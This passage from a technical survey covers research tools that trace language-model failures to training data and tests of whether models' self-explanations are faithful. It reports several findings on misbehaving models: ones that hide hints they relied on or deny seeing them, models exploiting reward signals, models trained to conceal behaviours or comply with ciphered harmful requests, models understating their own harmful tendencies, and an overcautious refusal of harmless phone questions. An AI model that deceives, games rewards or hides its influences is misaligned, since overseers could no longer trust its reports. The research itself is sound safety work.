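Murray and colleagues' first tool, SURF (surfacing unintended response failures), searches for prompts that trigger a behaviour in the wrong place. The user writes a rubric describing the failure, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right. SURF also needs a stock of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues had a language model extract theirs from a public post-training dataset. The search then goes as follows:

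1. Pick up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. Do this about 360 times.
2. Send the prompts to the model under investigation.
3. Have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts found so far. Give each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that used it.
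5. Repeat, picking attributes in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the attribute "asks who invented something" was used in two kept prompts, which scored 90 and 80, while "mentions the weather" was used in one, which scored 34. Their weights are the sums of these scores, 170 and 34, so the next round picks the first attribute five times as often. The scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Separate searches tend to converge on different failures, so the researchers typically ran 15 in parallel.

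SURF needs only the ability to send prompts and read answers, so it works on commercial models. For each model and rubric, Murray and colleagues counted the violations on the final 75 prompts from the searches. The violation rate for unwarranted contradiction was 52 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23 percent for GPT-5.1 and 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how well the search succeeded, not how often ordinary users see the failure. The failures persisted when the researchers reworded the best prompts in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version, with average failure rates still in the tens of percent in most experiments.

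Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's message in its apps, greatly reduced the failure rates. An investigator who tests only the app could therefore miss a fault that is still in the training data.

### From a bad answer to a property of the prompt

SURF finds bad answers but doesn't show what in the training data caused them. A second tool, TURF (tracing unintended responses via features), looks for the property of prompts that is linked to that kind of answer in the training data. Because TURF requires access to that data, Murray and colleagues applied it to Tülu 3, an assistant that the research institute Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with all its post-training data. They examined the supervised fine-tuning data, which consists of about 940,000 prompts with example answers that Tülu 3 was trained to imitate.

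To prepare the data, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt and ten of every answer. Software sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same property. TURF then analyses a bad answer in four steps:

1. One language model writes ten descriptions of the bad answer without seeing the rubric. A second one sees the rubric and picks the three descriptions most responsible for the violation.
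2. For each of those three, software retrieves the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data.
3. It counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions occurs among the prompts that go with those answers.
4. A language model describes the prompt that caused the failure. The description whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected cue.

The first model works without the rubric because a model given the rubric tends to write something like "didn't follow instructions", which restates the complaint and doesn't help to find similar answers.

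In one example, someone asks the model to explain mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in ten words or fewer and without code, but the model gives a long answer full of code. Of the prompts in the 1,000 retrieved examples, 847 mentioned a programming concept, 312 mentioned Python and 3 were in Korean.

These raw counts can mislead, because a property found in 80 percent of all prompts would score about 800 for almost any behaviour. An investigator should therefore also check how common the suspected cue is in the rest of the data.

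### What TURF found in Tülu 3's data

SURF showed that Tülu 3 writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. TURF traced this behavior to coding examples. Of the 1,000 retrieved, 831 had prompts with highly formal and elaborate vocabulary. That count alone doesn't show whether such vocabulary is more common in coding examples than in the rest of the data. However, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85 percent of those uses are in a single coding dataset, so at least one such word is concentrated in coding examples.

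A low count can also point to a real cause. Tülu 3 sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models. TURF's count was only 212 out of 1,000, but the whole dataset has just 220 prompts about the model's identity.

Another case involves a maths dataset that makes up 6.8 percent of the fine-tuning data. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, appears in 23 percent of its prompts, compared with 0.07 percent in the other maths datasets, and 65 percent of its answers use sympy, a Python package for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it may write a program and invent the output. In a cue insertion test, Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to maths questions from another source without changing their meaning. Tülu 3 then used sympy 50 percent more often and got fewer questions right, because the invented outputs were often wrong.

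They also rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions in the format of Tülu 3's data extraction tasks, which have headings such as "Context:" and ask for answers such as "YES". The new versions didn't ask for short answers, but Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. The results for Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, changed only slightly, so the new format probably didn't simply make the questions harder. A benchmark that used this format would underestimate Tülu 3's reasoning ability.

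Some faults can be found with a simpler search. Tülu 3 refused to answer harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search found several training examples of refusals to give technical details of that phone. Other training examples had bad answers. In one, a parent asked about encouraging a child to read, and the answer was a short story called "Alex's Literary Adventure".

### Retraining to test the cause

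The cue insertion tests show that Tülu 3 responds to LaTeX and to the extraction format, but not which training examples caused this. Murray and colleagues used a data ablation to test which training examples caused a different fault. One of Tülu 3's datasets contains about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer denies the claim. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

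The researchers varied the number of these rebuttals in the models' training data and the number of examples that accept a true invention. Models denied fewer true inventions when they were trained on fewer rebuttals or more examples of acceptance. All the models still rejected more than 90 percent of the false inventions. This is much stronger evidence than a count of similar examples, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it.

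The 250 rebuttals were only part of the cause. Leaving out the rest of the pushback dataset also made models deny true inventions less often. A tool that traces a behaviour to the most similar examples could miss this wider effect.

Another ablation examined a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which often ends its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". In the training data, the phrase ends the solutions to 93 percent of such problems, more than 100,000 examples. Models trained on the same problems with the phrase removed never used it, which rules out the earlier training on general text as its source.

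Murray and colleagues did not report similar ablations for formal vocabulary or LaTeX, so the evidence on where those two habits came from is still a correlation between the data and the behaviour.

### Labelling data with a sparse autoencoder

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same phrase without starting from a bad answer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given word. For an activation $x$, it computes

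$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $a$ is the list of features and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ so that $\hat{x}$ stays close to $x$ while few entries of $a$ are active. Because $a$ has many more entries than $x$, single features tend to correspond to things people can name. To label a feature, researchers show a language model some phrases that activate it and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. A label might be "mentions of dogs".

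Jiang and colleagues use these features to label data. They run each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of about 61,500 labelled features appear anywhere in it. The reader can be a different model from the one that trained on the data. For every pair of features, they then calculate the normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

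Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts with feature $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both $i$ and $j$. The score is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. If one feature appears in 10 percent of prompts, another appears in 10 percent of answers, and 9 percent of examples have both, the score is 0.91. Many high-scoring pairs are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

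The method was tested on 1,000 texts, including ten planted ones with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis. It recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read the same texts and listed correlations found the planted ones when the texts were shuffled into some orders but not others.

In a sample of 10,000 Tülu 3 examples, the method linked maths, lists and LaTeX in prompts to "hope" in answers. The researchers read the examples and found that the word came from the phrase "I hope it is correct". They listed five properties of prompts that might trigger the phrase and wrote new prompts to test them. Problems that had several parts and featured a character triggered it, even in some coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own assistant from the same family, never used the phrase. The researchers also found that the phrase was in the data because the developers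 had told the model that generated the maths data to include it.

The comparison with a language model doesn't show that this search needed a sparse autoencoder. Counting common phrases might also have revealed one that occurs in more than 100,000 answers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods gave similar results in searches for spurious correlations and poor-quality data.

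More seriously, sparse autoencoders can miss shortcuts in unfamiliar text. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder features and compared them with logistic regression on the model's raw activations. On eight datasets with altered test inputs, such as text in another language, the sparse autoencoder classifiers often did worse. One, meant to detect the phrase "living room", used eight features, including one for materials used in scientific experiments.

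An autoencoder's features depend on the text used to train it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a "refusal" feature that other researchers found in chat conversations and that stopped working on ordinary web text. They conclude that sparse autoencoders often find nothing when the data differ from their training data. The company that supplied Jiang and colleagues' autoencoder had also removed many features for harmful content, so a search with it could miss shortcuts involving such content. Failing to find shortcuts with an autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has none.

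### Tracing a trait through an internal direction

Sometimes the problem is a general trait, such as flattery or malice, that can show up in many different wordings. For language models, influence functions often pick out training examples that merely share words with the output under investigation. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead measure each example's effect on a concept vector $v$ that represents the trait. If $a(x)$ is the model's activation at one layer for input $x$, then $f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)$ measures how strongly the trait is present. The score for a training example $z$ is

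$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\nabla f_v(x_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

This is the usual influence function with the gradient of $f_v$ in place of the gradient of the test loss. As with TCAV, the user must first name the trait and obtain a vector for it.

In one example, a model recommended a black-market weapon to someone who wanted revenge, and the answer also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to group the influential training examples by topic. The ordinary influence function highlighted topics such as legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence, using a vector for "evil", highlighted criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

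The main tests used four datasets, each half sound examples and half objectionable opinions, harmful medical advice, insecure code or wrong maths solutions. Training on narrow material like this can make a model malicious on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples by their influence on "evil", removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. A language model judged how malicious the answers were. Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. In some cases, training on only the top 10 to 20 percent of its ranking made the model more malicious than training on the full dataset did.

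Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues also tested two approximations that need no gradients. If $y$ is the training answer to prompt $x$ and $y'$ is the answer the model already gives, they are

$$\text{Projection Difference}=v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big],\qquad \text{Vector Filter}=v\cdot a(x,y)$$

Suppose the training answer and the model's own answer both have a value of 2.0 along $v$. Training on that example would probably change little. Projection Difference gives it a score of 0, but Vector Filter still gives it 2.0. Vector Filter is faster because the model doesn't have to generate an answer to every training prompt.

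| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |

The approximations worked well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, as harmful opinions did. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on wrong maths solutions, which do not look malicious.

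Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OASST1, a real collection of conversations written by people, of which 2 to 3 percent are toxic. Training on all the English data raised Qwen2-7B's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score with an "evil" score of 0.8. The lower "evil" score is encouraging, but all three are near the bottom of a 100-point scale.

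### Wrong preferences in OLMo 2

After supervised fine-tuning, many developers train a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. These labels can also be wrong. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, looked for such errors in the 378,341 pairs that Ai2 used to train OLMo 2, another open model. The answers came from 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded them.

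Xiao and Aranguri searched without a particular failure in mind. For each training pair in a random sample, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one. For each of a set of ordinary user prompts, they subtracted the activations for OLMo 2's answer before this training stage from those for its answer afterwards. They then measured how closely each change in behaviour matched each training pair, grouped similar results and read the groups.

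Some groups showed harmless changes, such as bolder headings and longer replies to "Hello". In another group, the model had begun to comply with harmful requests that came with detailed instructions. The labels on the matching training pairs were reversed, marking an answer that complied with a harmful request as better than one that refused. The researchers found that OLMo 2 refused such requests on their own but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts of this kind, it gave a harmful answer 7.63 percent of the time.

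They averaged the changes over 150 such prompts to get a concept vector. They then ranked all the training pairs by their similarity to this vector and retrained the model. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs with LESS, a gradient-based method related to TracIn. The table shows how often the retrained models gave harmful answers after a change to 30,000 pairs.

| Choice of pairs | Pairs removed | Preferred answer switched |
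|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| LESS | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Concept vector | 2.86% | 1.66% |

The concept vector clearly identified pairs that mattered. But switching random pairs also reduced harmful answers, so part of the improvement from switching doesn't depend on finding the right pairs. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, LESS did better, with a rate of 3.75 percent compared with 5.13 percent for the concept vector.

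### Reinforcement learning and closed data

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward signal scores them, so a fault may lie in the reward, with no faulty example to find. The methods above only partly cover this stage. Murray and colleagues measured several of Tülu 3's shortcuts after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. The later stages unpredictably strengthened some shortcuts and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. The data ablations didn't include a full reinforcement learning stage, so they don't show how much correcting the earlier data would change the finished model.

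Tracing also requires the training data, and retraining from the right point requires copies of the model from earlier in training. Few developers release both. Outsiders can use SURF to find failures in a commercial model, but only its developer can check the cause.

In 2026, OpenAI investigated why its models had begun mentioning goblins often. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports the company's finding that ChatGPT's optional "nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. The reward signal for that personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited. The goblin mentions had also spread to other personalities, which OpenAI says can happen when developers reuse a model's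 rewarded answers as training data.

Outsiders can't repeat this analysis, and the published figures don't include a retraining test. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (2026). The company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the model still had the habit. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins unless they were relevant.

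## Asking a language model to explain its own answer

Someone who can't see a model's training data can still ask the model why it gave an answer. The reply, called a self-explanation, takes seconds to get and is written in ordinary sentences, so it can describe things that a heat map can't show, such as an applicant's tone. But the model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other output.

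A model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given the text so far. If the request comes after the answer, that text includes the question and the answer, which is enough to produce a convincing argument. The model can argue just as well for an answer that is wrong or came from someone else, so a fluent explanation shows only that it has learned what explanations look like. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that generating text this way gives the model no information about how it computed its answer.

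### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer because the model processes its own earlier words as it writes the next ones, whereas an explanation requested afterwards cannot. For example, a model multiplying two long numbers may need the intermediate results it has written down. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) cites an argument that written reasoning is necessary to a model's decision when the task is complex enough, but adds that this reasoning may still leave out some of the information the model used.

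Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is also a rationalisation if the answer was effectively settled before the reasoning began. Suppose an applicant's informal writing makes a model very likely to reject their loan application. The model may first write three sentences about debt that justify a rejection it would have given without them.

Models also take plainly illogical steps and carry on as if the steps were sound. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test of whether models can recognise such steps when shown their own solutions in a new conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed an error, and the paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors. But Claude also raised 40 false alarms in the same set of 69 questions, and spotting a mistake on a second reading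 doesn't show that the model detected it while writing.

### The hidden-cue test

A cue insertion test shows whether a cue changes a model's answers. The hidden-cue test also checks whether the model's explanation mentions the cue:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is A.
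3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to match the cue.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the cue.

If a model switches to A and justifies the choice entirely with facts from the question, its explanation omits something that changed the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test using hidden cues in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), text suggesting a particular answer significantly shifted the models' outputs, but their written reasoning did not mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues used hidden cues again in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), after developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. Some reasoning models have written that they saw no hint in a question when they had demonstrably used one.

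*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives disclosure rates for 12 open-weight reasoning models, which produce "thinking" text before the visible answer. The table covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. The first figure is what remains after subtracting the other three.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and visible answer | 32.3% |
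| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The visible answers mentioned the hint in about a third of these cases, compared with almost nine out of ten for the thinking text, so an investigator should read the thinking text whenever it is available. The rates varied widely between models and between kinds of hint.

An explanation can leave out a hint and still be accurate in what it includes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, an explanation might correctly describe how a model weighed two close options but omit the hint that decided between them. That may be enough for a user who wants to follow the argument, but it doesn't help someone looking for shortcuts, who needs to know about the hint.

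### Influences nobody planted

In a hidden-cue test, the researcher chooses the cue. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for influences that nobody had chosen, and tested seven models on screening job candidates, approving loans and admitting students. For each task, a language model reads 30 inputs and proposes properties that might affect the decision. It then rewrites many inputs in two versions, one that promotes the property and one that removes or reverses it. The model being tested decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.

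Arcuschin and colleagues call a property an "unverbalized bias" if it changes decisions significantly more often in one direction than in the other, and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. They use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about religion. The model rejected one application, and its stated reason was that the applicant's debts were too high for their income. It approved the other on the stated grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

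That pair alone doesn't prove that religion mattered, because a model's decisions vary by chance and each version received only one response. The evidence is the direction of the changes across 2,500 applications. If chance alone caused them, roughly as many applications would succeed only in the first version as only in the second. An effect of 3.7 points could arise if, say, 150 succeeded only in the first version and 57 only in the second.

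The search also found influences that earlier manual studies of such decisions had not covered. Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.4 percentage points higher when the application was formally written, and 4.8 points higher when it indicated that the applicant was proficient in English.

A model may have few unverbalized biases because it mentions more of its influences. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related property in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. Of 30 properties that were unverbalized biases in other models, ten did not count as unverbalized biases for Grok because its reasoning mentioned them.

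Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain properties without revealing that it was doing so. The search detected 34 of the 40 planted biases. The method's weak point is the rewriting, which can change more than the intended property. A quality check removed 42 percent of the proposed properties for this reason, but it may have missed some flawed rewrites.

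### The prediction test

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hidden-cue tests become less informative as models improve, because better models are less easily swayed by cues. They propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. For example, if a model says it diagnosed heart disease mainly because of a patient's age, and this is true, an observer who reads the explanation should predict more accurately what the model would diagnose for a similar patient of a different age.

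The test uses tables of real data, such as patient records, with each row turned into a question:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another row that differs from the first in no more than two columns.
3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the new question.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again after also reading the explanation.
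5. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. Because a predictor that is already accurate has less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also calculate

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

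The normalised gain is 1 if explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they don't help, and negative if they make predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 percent, which is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the normalised gain is 0.35.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations from every model helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which suggests that self-explanations contain some useful information.

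To test whether any sensible argument for the same answer would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families. In the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9 percent with the model's own explanation and 31.7 percent with another model's. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model, and it weakens the argument that a model has no access at all to how it decides.

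But the other model's explanation provided most of the benefit. Predictors were right about 71 percent of the time without any explanation, so the 4.3-point advantage in normalised gain from a model's own explanation amounts to roughly one more correct prediction in a hundred. Predictors therefore mostly learned things that another model could work out from the question and answer.

The normalised gain also varied widely around the average. It was 42.8 percent on diabetes records but only 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (−30.4 percent). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

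Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, which happened in about 5 to 15 percent of cases. Some of these predictors might also have been wrong without the explanation. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points from explanations, while the others gained 11 or 12, because the strongest two already predicted better without explanations.

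With the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the thinking text did. The thinking text averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the relevant parts of the thinking text may have been harder to find. This result is compatible with the disclosure rates in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, because a long chain of thought is more likely to mention a stray hint even though a short explanation may state the model's general rule better.

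The main limitation for finding data faults is that the paired questions differ only in the table's columns. If a model relied on the wording shared by all the questions, its explanations could omit this without making the predictions less accurate.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

A model can also write its own counterfactual explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify texts, edit each text as little as possible so that their own answer would change, and then classify the edited version. The two tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive or negative and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

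Larger models did much better. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its answer 4 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the largest. Across all the tests, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

Even a successful edit can be weak evidence of what the model relied on for its original answer. In the paper's example, a model turns a review that calls a film "dull" and "predictable" into one that calls it "engaging" and "enjoyable". Almost any competent classifier would change its answer after this edit, whatever it had relied on in the original. The edit shows that the model can make a review sound positive. To expose a shortcut, the model would have to change only the improper cue, such as the name of a director whose films had mostly received bad reviews in the training data.

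Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the important words before editing. This usually moved the edits closer to the words that people had marked as evidence. With Qwen 2.5 32B on film reviews, the share of edits that fell on those words rose from 43 to 60 percent, but the share that changed the model's answer fell from 92 to 82 percent. The explanations had become more plausible and less faithful. Listing the words first made edits more likely to change the answer in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but less likely for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks.

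### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues think existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Most of these tests alter the input and compare the outputs, but a language model may give different answers to the same input. A missing comma may also change its answer. If someone removes the words the model cited, it may still give the same answer by using general knowledge. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

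These objections are strongest against tests that run each input once and draw conclusions from single cases. Arcuschin and colleagues avoid this by counting changes in both directions over many inputs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of randomness by collecting repeated answers. For Qwen3-32B, they measured a normalised gain of 35.6 percent, while a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8 percent. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score. Sensitivity to trivial changes is harder to rule out. A hidden-cue test could include a comparison group with irrelevant remarks of similar length, to show how often any added sentence changes the answer.

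Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to treat self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate rather than as accounts of what the model did, but they still hold that it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation. A self-explanation can suggest which cue an investigator should test, which is useful even if the suggestion often turns out to be wrong.

### Training models to give faithful explanations

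Since people can measure whether a cue changed a model's answer, they can also reward the model for correctly reporting whether it did. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, did this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. In one of their examples, the model answers a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding the word "secretly" might change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The model's explanation should mention "secretly" if the word changed the answer, and leave it out otherwise.

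To score a model, they calculate the correlation between influence and mention. With $a$ cases where the word mattered and the explanation mentioned it, $b$ where it mattered but went unmentioned, $c$ where it didn't matter but appeared anyway, and $d$ where it neither mattered nor appeared, the correlation is

$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Suppose the inserted word changed the answer in 50 of 100 cases. If the explanation mentions the word in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the other 50, $\phi$ is 0.6. Mentioning every inserted word would not improve a model's score.

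The researchers first trained the Llama and Qwen models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose from near zero to about 0.54 for Llama and 0.55 for Qwen. But when asked to explain their decisions, the same models still tended to omit the word or write that it had no effect. Their explanations changed after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for mentioning what had influenced the decision and omitting what had not. For inserted words, the correlation between mention and influence ($\phi$) reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen.

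Cheah and colleagues also trained the models on hints about what the user or a teacher believed, and report scores of 0.664 and 0.607. They report the same two scores for the yes-or-no task, so one pair may be a copying error.

The training carried over to new datasets better than to new kinds of cue. Llama, trained only on inserted words, scored 0.178 on hints about beliefs, but no similar effect appeared in the other direction or for Qwen. A model trained this way might therefore still omit an unfamiliar shortcut from its explanation. Cheah and colleagues labeled the influential words before the training and never updated the labels, although training can change a model's decisions. Some of the improvement may come from decisions that shifted to fit the old labels.

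### Describing a learned trait

An investigator can also ask a model about its general behaviour rather than about one answer. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) that models trained on narrow data can describe the trait they learned from it, even though the data contain no description of that trait. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the three experiments with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

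| Training data | Question asked afterwards | Answers classed as self-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing gambles over guaranteed rewards | Whether it prefers risk or safety | 100% |
| Writing code with security flaws | Whether its code is secure | 82% |
| Steering people into using the word "ring" | Which of ten words it wants the user to say | 72% |

A model that correctly describes a tendency it learned in training may not be observing its own behaviour. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of this effect by adding one fixed vector to a model's activations. A vector that pushes a model towards risky choices could also make "risk" a more likely reply to a question about its preferences. The vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and using one in place of the other rarely produced self-aware answers. This suggests that the model learned separate tendencies rather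 than a general ability to examine itself. Its description can still be useful to an investigator because it correctly names the tendency.

A model's self-reports can also change as further training changes its behavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly malicious, and then on data that reverses this. The malicious versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and corrected versions rated themselves.

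Results are less encouraging for traits that nobody trained in on purpose. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as whether they would give in to pressure or misuse a tool. Asking the same questions about capable AI agents in general gave equally good predictions. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The one consistent effect of asking in the first person was that models understated harmful behaviour. A planted trait makes a model unlike others, so a generic description would miss it. Ordinary models may have more in common, so a generic description may be mistaken for self-knowledge.

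Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to make such reports. They gave hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B different known behaviours, then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. The adapter also works on copies that weren't part of its training. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a troubling behaviour. Given ten guesses per model, an automated investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool.

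### Naming the trait and naming the examples

Even a correct report of a trait may leave out its cause. Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to a model trained to exploit the flaws of a reward model, which scores answers during training. With the adapter, the trained model reported 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with 2 without it, but never reported their shared aim of getting high scores.

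In another experiment, Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. Self-reports produced with the adapter often revealed that a model would comply with harmful requests, but they never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues think this is because the cipher's name appeared only in the users' messages, which the models had not learned to write. If so, self-reports may be especially poor at revealing faults in a training set's prompts, such as the formal vocabulary that makes Tülu 3 write code.

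It is even harder for a model to name the training examples behind its answer, because training adjusts its weights without recording which example caused which adjustment. A model trained on insecure code can correctly say that its code is insecure, but that doesn't identify the files it learned from or show whether they came from a careless supplier or a deliberate attack. If asked for the source, the model can produce a plausible one the same way it produces any other explanation.

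A developer with the training data can start from the reported trait, for instance by using TURF to search for similar answers or by building a concept vector for the trait. The developer still needs to test the examples found this way by retraining, because they may be only part of the cause, as with Tülu 3's rebuttals of false inventions.

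## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Testers check a heat map by changing the model or its input and seeing whether the explanation fits the result, because they don't already know what the model relied on. They can scramble the model's weights, delete parts of the input, retrain the model on inputs with those parts missing, or add a suspected cue. The first three procedures mostly assess an attribution method in general, while adding a cue tests a specific suspicion about one model, which is usually what an investigator looking for data faults needs to do.

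### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that any attribution method should pass. They computed a heat map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from output to input, recomputing the map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks the same as the original, the map can't be describing what the trained network learned.

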